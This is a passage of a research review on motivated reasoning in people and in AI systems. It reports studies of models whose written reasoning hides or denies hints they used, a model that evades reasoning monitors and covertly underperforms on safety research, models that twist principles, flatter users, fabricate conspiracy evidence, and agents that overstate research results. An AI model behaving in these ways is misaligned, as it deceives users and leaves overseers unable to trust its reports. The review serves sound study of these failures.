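Newer studies have mostly found the same. Otten and colleagues (2026), in *Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability*, ran two preregistered experiments in which people wrote about flawed scientific evidence on divisive topics. People who were better at judging evidence slanted their accounts towards their own beliefs as much as others did, but their accounts were generally more accurate and more open about the flaws. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, had 504 people in Britain rate nearly 5,000 news messages between them. Any link between bias and cognitive reflection, the tendency to question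 one's first answer, was probably small, and on political topics reflection was more likely to go with less bias than with more.

Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, found an important exception when they gave people in Austria, Germany and Britain a quiz about the news and measured their ability with abstract puzzles. People with higher puzzle scores were better at recognising the truth, even when it contradicted their views, and overall they were about as biased as everyone else. But on a set of questions about public health and controversial science, people with more education were more biased, and people with higher puzzle scores were more inclined to keep an answer they liked after seeing evidence against it.

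The researchers suggest that opinions about science matter more to educated people's sense of who they are, and they found that educated people did hold stronger views on science. If they are right, ability may amplify bias on the subjects that clever people care about most. One set of topics is weak support for a general rule, but this idea might explain why the Swedish results for refugees and quotas differed.

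Intelligence may also affect how people feel about their opponents. *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Reflection, and Attitudes Towards Ideological Groups* (2024) reports that Americans with higher cognitive ability showed more favouritism towards groups that share their politics and more hostility towards groups that don't. In a second study of 3,498 people, cognitive reflection showed no such link. Disliking the other side could make it harder for rival groups to reach a deal, though it is different from misreading evidence.

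Overall, the evidence suggests that greater cognitive ability makes people more accurate but leaves them about as biased. It doesn't rule out larger effects in either direction on particular topics.

### Do cleverer people cooperate more?

Intelligence could help people solve shared problems even if it doesn't reduce their bias. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in experiments published in 2019. They divided students into two groups, with higher and lower intelligence test scores, and had them play repeated games with others in their group.

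The most revealing game was the prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem for two players. In the repeated version, a player who cheats gains a little now but risks losing the partner's cooperation in later rounds. The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over time, the higher scorers came to cooperate almost always, while the lower scorers cooperated less.

The difference between the groups disappeared when a pair was less likely to play further rounds together, so the higher scorers were not simply nicer. Intelligence seems to have helped students see that cheating would cost them later and stick to a strategy that took account of it. When the same economists mixed the two groups in later work, the lower scorers earned more than they had among themselves, and the higher scorers earned less.

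The economist Garett Jones makes a much larger claim in *Hive Mind* (2015), that people gain more from living among people who score highly on intelligence tests than from scoring highly themselves, partly because high scorers cooperate more. Within a country, an extra point on an intelligence test goes with roughly 1% higher wages, but between countries an extra point on the national average goes with roughly 6% higher income per person. Jones had earlier compared prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities and found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points on their university's average entrance test score.

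The comparison between countries is weak evidence. Many of the national averages, especially for poor countries, come from small or unrepresentative samples. Good schools, food and health care raise both test scores and incomes, and rich countries can afford more of all three. The experiments are better evidence because the students played the same game for the same stakes.

Those experiments suggest that intelligence can ease a collective action problem when the same people keep meeting and can punish cheats. They give less reason to expect cooperation from a state that expects to grow too strong for anyone to punish. Better cooperation can also harm people outside the group, as when gangs fix the price of water.

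### Beyond the human range

All of these studies compare people with other people, and a superintelligence would lie far outside the range they cover. Stagnaro and his colleagues found that numeracy had almost no effect on bias, with a margin of error of about 4 points for each unit of numeracy. That is precise enough to be useful for comparing voters, but over another ten units the margin would grow to about 40 points in either direction, far more than the 9-point bias itself. This calculation also assumes that the relationship stays linear, which it may not.

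People who differ in intelligence have much the same motives. A brilliant physicist wants her friends to like her, just as her neighbours do, so comparing her with them shows roughly what happens when ability changes and motives don't. A machine might not have that motive. It might instead have learned to give the answers that its graders score highly. Its bias would then depend on its training, and the human studies reveal little about that.

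The cause of the bias may be a better guide to how a superintelligence would reason. In Kahan's explanation, people accept a pleasing answer because finding the correct one takes effort. A mind that could work out both percentages without effort would have no reason to settle for the wrong answer about the skin cream. The same could be true of many questions that divide people because the evidence is hard to interpret.

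But a superintelligence would find other questions hard. Cefala and her colleagues compared their quiz with easier ones in earlier research, and concluded that people are more biased when questions are more difficult. If that holds for other minds, greater intelligence would shift bias from simple questions to difficult ones, such as how a water subsidy will affect a country's politics over 30 years. People would find errors in the answers to those questions hardest to detect.

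Stanovich and West's students could set their beliefs aside when told to. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at this, but it might still need an instruction or a trained habit to check an answer it had no reason to doubt.

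## Do AI systems give reasons that are not their reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson could test shoppers' explanations because they knew that position affected which stockings people chose. AI researchers can run the same kind of test with tighter control. They can ask a language model the same question twice, with and without some influence, and the second attempt starts with no memory of the first.

### How a model reasons in writing

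A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written affects what comes next. Most recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408. Once the two smaller results are in the text, the model can use them to reach the total. Writing out reasoning makes models much more accurate on hard problems.

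The calculations that produce each word a language model writes happen inside the network, and the text shows only their output. The model's answer can depend on the reasoning steps it writes out, on something in the question that those steps omit, or on both. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test in which researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and make it answer immediately. If the answer is the same however early they cut, the later sentences probably had no effect on it. The explanation could still be true, because the model may have gone through the same steps internally before writing them down.

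### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the most widely used test in 2023. They added a misleading cue to a question, then checked whether the cue changed the model's answer and whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. In one version, the model first saw several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. It then had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence about sport. Without the pattern, the model reasoned correctly that footballers shoot from outside the 18-yard box. After seeing the pattern, it chose option A, "implausible", and explained that "the eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that biasing the questions lowered accuracy by up to 36% and that the explanations didn't mention the bias.

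Anthropic ran a larger test on models trained to reason at length, described in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

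Young then gave a similar test to 12 models that anyone can download or run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. An AI judge decided that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied widely with the kind of hint.

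| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model itself chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| A label attached to the question marks it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the target answer to option A. It changed too few answers to compare with the others.

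These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. A second method, mainly a search for words such as "professor", put the figure for the professor hint at 97.3%. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, not just mentioned it. So the models' reasoning usually mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as independent work. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's study used more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in between. A single percentage therefore can't describe how honest a model's reasoning is.

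People who read only a model's final answer learn much less about what influenced it than people who also read its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since the questions asked the model only to pick an option. Outright denial is harder to excuse. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

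### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an incomplete explanation can still give a model's actual reason. For example, a model given a hint that the answer is C might check C first, find a good argument for it and report only the argument. The explanation would leave out the hint, but the argument might still be what settled the answer.

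This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation. It is weaker when the hint points to a wrong answer, as in Young's study, because reasoning that reaches a wrong answer must contain a mistake, and the model didn't make that mistake without the hint.

Another result suggests that models mainly mention hints that are harmful. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young also describes, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints in its reasoning 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. It may need to discuss a hint only when the hint conflicts with its own working.

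### Contradictions in ordinary questions

Most conversations contain no planted hints, so these experiments could exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", chosen so that giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction. Fifteen leading models answered each question ten times.

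In one pair, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

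Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04% when it reasoned at length before answering. These rates are much lower than those in hint tests, partly because they are shares of all pairs, including the great majority in which nothing went wrong, while Young's covered only cases where a hint had already changed the answer.

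A contradiction doesn't prove that the answer came before the reasons. Different wording might lead a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, and its stated reasons could still be the ones that produced each answer. About half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs differed in the facts but not in the type of argument, so faulty recall could explain some of these. Another 18% used the same facts but different arguments, which faulty recall can't explain.

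More direct evidence suggests that models sometimes settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. Researchers can train a simple program to predict a model's answer from its internal activity before the model has written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer". Arcuschin and colleagues cite an experiment by Cox in which researchers made models switch answers, and the models invented facts to support the new ones. This resembles the split-brain patient's account of the shovel, though researchers can repeat the experiment with models as often as they like.

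*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an open-ended request in which a model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Its choices always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its reasoning, the model said it chose the show for its fame, which the paper lists as an example of a stated reason that misses the real cause. Researchers can test such a reason by changing the request and checking whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. If fame was the reason, for instance, adding a more famous show to the list should make a difference.

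### How training could reward convincing reasons

A language model may pick up the habit of one-sided argument in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict human writing. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a version of Meta's Llama model with only this first stage gave unfaithful answers in 3.25% of question pairs. A later version with further training did so in 2.09%, so the later stages can't be the whole cause.

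Developers then often train models on people's approval. Suppose a grader compares two answers about water filters, can't tell which is right, and gives the higher score to the one with the more convincing explanation. Training on that score makes the model more likely to write similar explanations, even if the answer was wrong. Training on approval can also teach a model to flatter its users.

Training on results that a program can check removes this reward for persuasion, at least if the program checks every step, as with the Riemann proof. But developers often check only the final answer. A model that reaches 408 by sound steps then gets the same reward as one that writes nonsense and reaches 408 anyway.

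Arcuschin and colleagues found unjustified leaps in AI models' answers to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for students. One problem asked for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, saw that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct, but in a separate conversation the same model judged the step invalid. Models that had no training on checkable answers made such leaps more often, so this training doesn't create the problem, but it doesn't reliably remove it either.

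Training with an imperfect check can make the problem worse. Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded them for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow the hints, but their reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models trained towards goals that conflicted with written principles they later received. As training went on, the models broke the principles more often, and their reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to justify doing so.

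If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor the model's reasoning, so that those systems keep working.

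### Is this the same as human rationalisation?

Jones's Baptist wanted to believe that he had weighed the evidence fairly. Gemini's answers about the salt flat have no obvious wish of this kind behind them, since nobody had rewarded it for denying that one place is south of another. More likely, something in the wording made "no" the more probable answer, and the model wrote reasons to fit. This is still rationalisation, because the stated reasons did not produce the answer, but it requires no wish or self-deception.

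Some unfaithful explanations aren't rationalisations. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes reasoning built to justify an answer already fixed from reasoning with gaps or irrelevant steps. A student who gets lost in a calculation and guesses has given a bad explanation, but wasn't defending an answer chosen in advance.

The behaviour of the models that distorted their principles more closely resembles human motivated reasoning, because training had pushed them towards a conclusion and they adjusted their arguments to reach it. But the experiment shows only which conclusion their reasoning favoured. It doesn't show that the models wanted anything, and the same training pressure could produce this result without any inner conflict.

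How to correct false reasons depends on why they are given. More information does little for a person who wants to keep believing something, but a model that gives false reasons because its training never rewarded true ones may improve with different training. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method by Turpin and others that trains models to state what influenced them. It cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%, though a model trained to mention certain influences might still omit those its trainers hadn't thought of.

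### Are more capable models more faithful?

The evidence is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that early studies that interfered with models' reasoning found signs that larger models' written reasoning was less faithful to how they reached their answers. One likely reason is that a larger model can answer more questions without writing out steps, so its answers depend less on the steps it does write.

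In all three pairs of models that Arcuschin and colleagues compared on the Putnam problems, the model trained to reason at length took fewer unacknowledged leaps. But when they let Claude 3.7 Sonnet write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 1,024, its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. It had often declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but under the higher one it more often invented grounds for a yes or a no.

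Young found no strong link between a model's size and its faithfulness, but size is a poor measure of ability. The study also reports how many questions each model answered correctly without hints. The six most accurate models acknowledged hints about 78% of the time on average, and the other six about 60%. Twelve models are too few to establish a trend, and the more accurate ones may simply have had better training, but these figures don't support the idea that ability makes explanations less faithful.

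OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, mostly in tests where it was told to try. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra was also much better than its predecessor at altering its written reasoning on request. A model that can control its explanations won't necessarily give false ones, but any false ones are harder to catch. In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. Mowshowitz discusses this finding in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

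Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful may depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the model's ability alone. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by planting errors in the written steps and checking whether they carry through to the rest, and finds that the task's difficulty affects how much the steps matter. A model that can't multiply two long numbers internally has to use what it writes. But a model that needs to write out its steps may still leave out part of its reasoning. In Anthropic's study, models acknowledged hints less often on the harder set of questions, perhaps because a hint is most useful to a model that can't find the answer itself.

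If this is right, a superintelligence's explanations would be most dependable on problems it found hard. But many questions that people find very hard would be easy for it, and it could settle them without writing anything. Any reasons it then gave would be for its readers' benefit, and it could complete the task without those being its real reasons.

### When nobody can check the answer

It doesn't matter much why Claude tried a particular step in the Riemann proof, because a computer checked the step. A city council choosing between two water contractors has no such check. Suppose a machine recommends the first contractor because the mayor's request mentioned it favourably, but gives the contractor's lower repair costs as the reason. The costs may well be lower, and the council can confirm that. But it still wouldn't know that a differently worded request would have produced the opposite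 advice, with an equally accurate point about the second contractor's experience.

An argument is evidence for a conclusion only if it would have been harder to make were the conclusion wrong. Suppose the council initially gives a recommendation a 50% chance of being right. If the machine can find a convincing argument for 90% of right recommendations but only 30% of wrong ones, hearing a convincing argument raises the chance to 75%. If it can find one for 90% of wrong recommendations too, the chance stays at 50%. A more capable machine would probably give better advice, but its arguments could also be less useful for telling good advice from bad. Epoch AI has already found AI agents writing up weak research results as stronger than they were, and it could tell only because it had measured the results itself.

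Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is better for spotting bad answers than for certifying good ones. The council therefore learns more from finding an obvious error in the machine's case for a contractor than from finding none.

The council could also use their method, which can expose some bad advice even when no one knows the right answer. It could ask in separate conversations whether the first contractor is better than the second and whether the second is better than the first. It could then ask again with the names swapped or the mayor's remark removed. If removing only the remark changed the advice, the repair costs were not the whole reason for it. But a machine that always favoured the larger company would still answer consistently, whatever reasons it gave.

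## Does AI advice correct people or confirm them?

Few people would test a machine's advice that thoroughly. A voter who opposes paying for clean water abroad is more likely to ask a chatbot once whether corrupt officials would steal the money. Good evidence that most of the money pays for pipes might change his mind. If the chatbot agrees with him, he will cast the same vote with a better argument. Researchers have produced both results in experiments, depending largely on what the AI was trained or told to do.

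### How models learn to agree

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In comparisons of the kind developers use to train models, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one, and so did the programs that developers train to imitate these choices and then use to score a model's answers.

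Training on people's preferences may not fully explain why models give in to users. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Versions trained only to predict text seldom dropped an answer because a user objected. Every version with further training sometimes did, including those not yet trained on people's preferences. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

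When a model changes its answer to agree with a user, it isn't always flattery, since the user may be right. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and object that none of this research checks how people perceive the answers.

### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal life, where there is no answer key. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The researchers also gave the models descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's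 signature onto a piece of work. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so current ones may do better.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who got support rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who got criticism, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. The differences were larger for the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who got criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with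 50% of those who got support.

Participants nevertheless thought the supportive answers were better, had more trust in the AI that gave them, and said they were more likely to come back to it. They often called it "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its support affected them just as much.

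None of the experiments had a neutral adviser, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. The difference could therefore mean that support made people more stubborn or that criticism made them more humble. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment on political opinions, included conversations about something else for comparison. An AI that argued against people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but an AI that argued for their views had no detectable effect. Quarrels may differ from political opinions, where people may already have heard every argument for their own side. But if the same is true of quarrels, flattery is harmful mainly because it replaces criticism that would have done some good.

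Criticism isn't always deserved, either. In the experiment with real quarrels, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the critical AI gave disapproving responses to everyone assigned to it. Some of the people it made more willing to apologise may have done little wrong.

### Can evidence move a conspiracy believer?

Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* describes the usual explanation for why people hold on to conspiracy theories, which is that the theories meet psychological needs and help people keep their place in a group. If that explanation is right, believers would use any new information to defend their theories rather than reconsider them.

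In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether AI could change the minds of 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk some of them out of it by answering that evidence, and discussed something unrelated with a comparison group. Among those it tried to persuade, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

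In a follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which mattered. Participants initially rated their belief at about 80 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the conversation was like | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| The AI argued with facts, as in 2024 | 10.9 points |
| It gave facts but did not try to persuade | 11.6 |
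| It wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Participants knew it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| It tried to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, though the groups were too small to reveal differences of much less than six points. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 after one on an unrelated topic. A single message written for the participant worked about four fifths as well as a whole conversation. Belief also fell among people who called the theory very important to their worldview, and among people whose friends and family mostly believed it too.

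Most participants became less confident in response to facts, which people who used their intellect only to defend their existing views would have had no reason to do. But most lost only some of their confidence. After the second experiment, average belief was still 66 out of 100, and only 23% of those who had leaned towards a theory ended up leaning against it.

AI can draw on decades of published evidence about old conspiracy theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, but it has much less evidence when an event is only days old. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited 472 people soon after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 soon after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them suspected a conspiracy. Talking to the AI lowered their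 belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and advising people to wait for reliable information.

### The same skill in the other direction

AI may be able to talk people into false beliefs with invented facts, as well as out of them with real ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against it. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The researchers then tested the ordinary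 version of GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracies just as readily and almost as effectively.

One person began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the AI made up evidence for this, the person was 99% sure. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, lowered this to 10%. Overall, participants thought the AI that promoted a theory gave better arguments and more new information than the one that argued against it.

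The AI was in some ways better at correcting conspiracy beliefs than at promoting them. About 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely affected how well it corrected them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But these safeguards protect people only if whoever controls the AI wants them in place.

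Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that listeners are less of a safeguard against persuasive AI than one might hope. They had AI systems and people compete to change opinions on British policy in text conversations with thousands of participants. The human competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more.

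When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 at full speed. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people's views shifted than the number of accurate claims. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

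This is awkward for Mercier and Sperber's view that people are good judges of other people's arguments. In the card problem, everyone can see the cards, so a listener can check the argument. Nobody can check 37 facts about immigration or housing in a conversation of about 14 minutes. A listener can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow, but usually has to take the facts on trust. A superintelligence could supply more facts, faster, on subjects fewer people understand.

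### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic somebody else had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary use, with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Compared with an ordinary chatbot alone, the covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

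The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, so it may have had few chances to argue. The result therefore doesn't prove that a hidden argument is weaker than an open one, but it suggests that an AI can't do much to change the minds of people who don't want to discuss a subject. That limits correction as much as manipulation, because a believer in a conspiracy theory has to agree to the conversation before the facts can have any effect.

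Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies could use the technology. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An adviser that people consult every day could renew the effect each time, but in the one experiment that tested this, eight weeks of regular use had little effect.

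### Changed minds and changed conduct

Most of these experiments measured beliefs or intentions, which people don't always act on. In studies of elections in 2024 and 2025, about one in ten people in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote after talking to a chatbot that favoured one side. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand, one of the researchers, points out that people may not vote the way they say they will.

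Some experiments also measured outcomes other than the belief itself, and found smaller effects on them. The conversations about the Kirk assassination did not change support for political violence, though few participants supported it to begin with. Argyle and colleagues (2025) used AI to make people's political views more moderate, and found weaker and less consistent effects on how those people would treat their opponents. In the research on promoting conspiracies, participants also wrote mock social media posts. The posts improved greatly after the AI argued against a theory but changed little after it argued for one, so people who had become more inclined to believe a theory were not much more likely to spread it.

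Hackenburg and colleagues measured behavior by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers from a firm that had long worked for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they think, at least when the sum is small and they decide on the spot. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraiser conversations had a detectable effect on giving.

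Cheng's letters fall somewhere between stating an intention and acting on it. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but nobody in the experiments had to deliver one to a person who might refuse it.

### Who chooses the adviser?

In the experiments, researchers chose which AI each participant talked to and set its goal. Outside the laboratory, developers decide how a model behaves and users choose which one to ask. In an interview published by To Vima, Rand says commercial chatbots mostly give good information about conspiracy theories but are also meant to produce answers people like, so it is unclear how often they will correct someone.

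Some models are more persuasive than others even when given the same instructions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Users' preferences encourage flattery. If people return more often to the chatbot that takes their side, a company that trains its model to criticise them will lose some customers, unless they can tell that the criticism helps. An engineer whose chatbot approves the wrong pump will find out when the water stops, and will want a better adviser. But someone whose chatbot approves of how he treated his brother may never learn that an apology would have ended the quarrel. Competition between companies should therefore improve advice where mistakes soon become obvious, and may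 make it worse where they don't.

A user who dislikes an answer can also rephrase the question or try another chatbot. If the model gives in to pushback, objecting is enough. Each takes a few seconds, while finding another doctor or lawyer who will give a different answer takes time and money.

The evidence conflicts on whether warning people about biased AI advice helps them discount it. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from an AI that favoured one side. Their views shifted towards that side, and warnings about the AI's bias made no difference. *Just the Facts* likewise found no clear effect from telling people that the AI would try to change their minds. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found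 that a general warning before the conversation helped. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosure reduced persuasion, in an experiment where some participants saw the chatbot's exact instructions. Knowing what an AI has been instructed to do may be more useful than knowing that it could be biased, but these experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

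### Advice for decisions already taken

Governments and companies could get agreeable advice long before chatbots. In 1981 the researchers Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations collect much of the information they use to justify a decision after they have more or less made it. They thought this was partly for show, because commissioning a report makes a manager look careful and rational. If a mayor promises a contract to a friend and then commissions a study that recommends the friend's firm, citing the study is rationalisation even if the study is honest and every sentence in it is true.

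AI makes it much easier to keep asking for advice until one answer is favorable. Suppose half of a mayor's projects are sound, and an honest AI approves 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. If she asks once and publishes the answer, an approval raises the chance that a project is sound from 50% to 80%. Now suppose she asks ten times, changing the wording or the model, and publishes only an approval. Almost all sound projects will get at least one, but so will 89% of the unsound ones. A published approval then raises the chance only from 50% to 53%, even if the AI never flatters her. The calculation assumes that the ten answers are independent. They wouldn't be if she kept asking the same model the same question, so varying both the model and the wording would improve her chances of getting an approval.

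Officials can also choose which advice to follow. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands, in experiments published in 2023. In one, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Another experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. But it took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful. The experiments tested how people respond to advice they are given, so they can't show how often institutions request advice that supports what they already want to do.

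Other people can read an institution's reasons and have motives to attack them, a safeguard that a person alone with a chatbot lacks. The mayor's opponents could use AI to check her figures in an afternoon, or ask it the same question and publish a different answer. The policy researcher Carol Weiss argued in 1979 that using research as political ammunition can be legitimate, provided nobody distorts the research and all sides have access to it.

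Both conditions could fail with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion might help small charities and campaigners compete with richer rivals, but that governments and large companies might get the best systems first. Even if everyone had the same system, its developer could decide which positions it would argue for. If the developer blocked criticism of the mayor's contractor, equal access would not help her opponents.

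## What does the answer change about plans for advanced AI?

A mayor who shops around for favourable advice today could do the same with a superintelligence. This complicates the plan, shared by many people who work on advanced AI, to solve alignment and then let a superintelligence solve everything else. Solving alignment means getting the superintelligence to pursue the goals its makers intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls the outlook behind this plan "all or nothing", because it assumes that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or alignment succeeds and the superintelligence solves the remaining problems.

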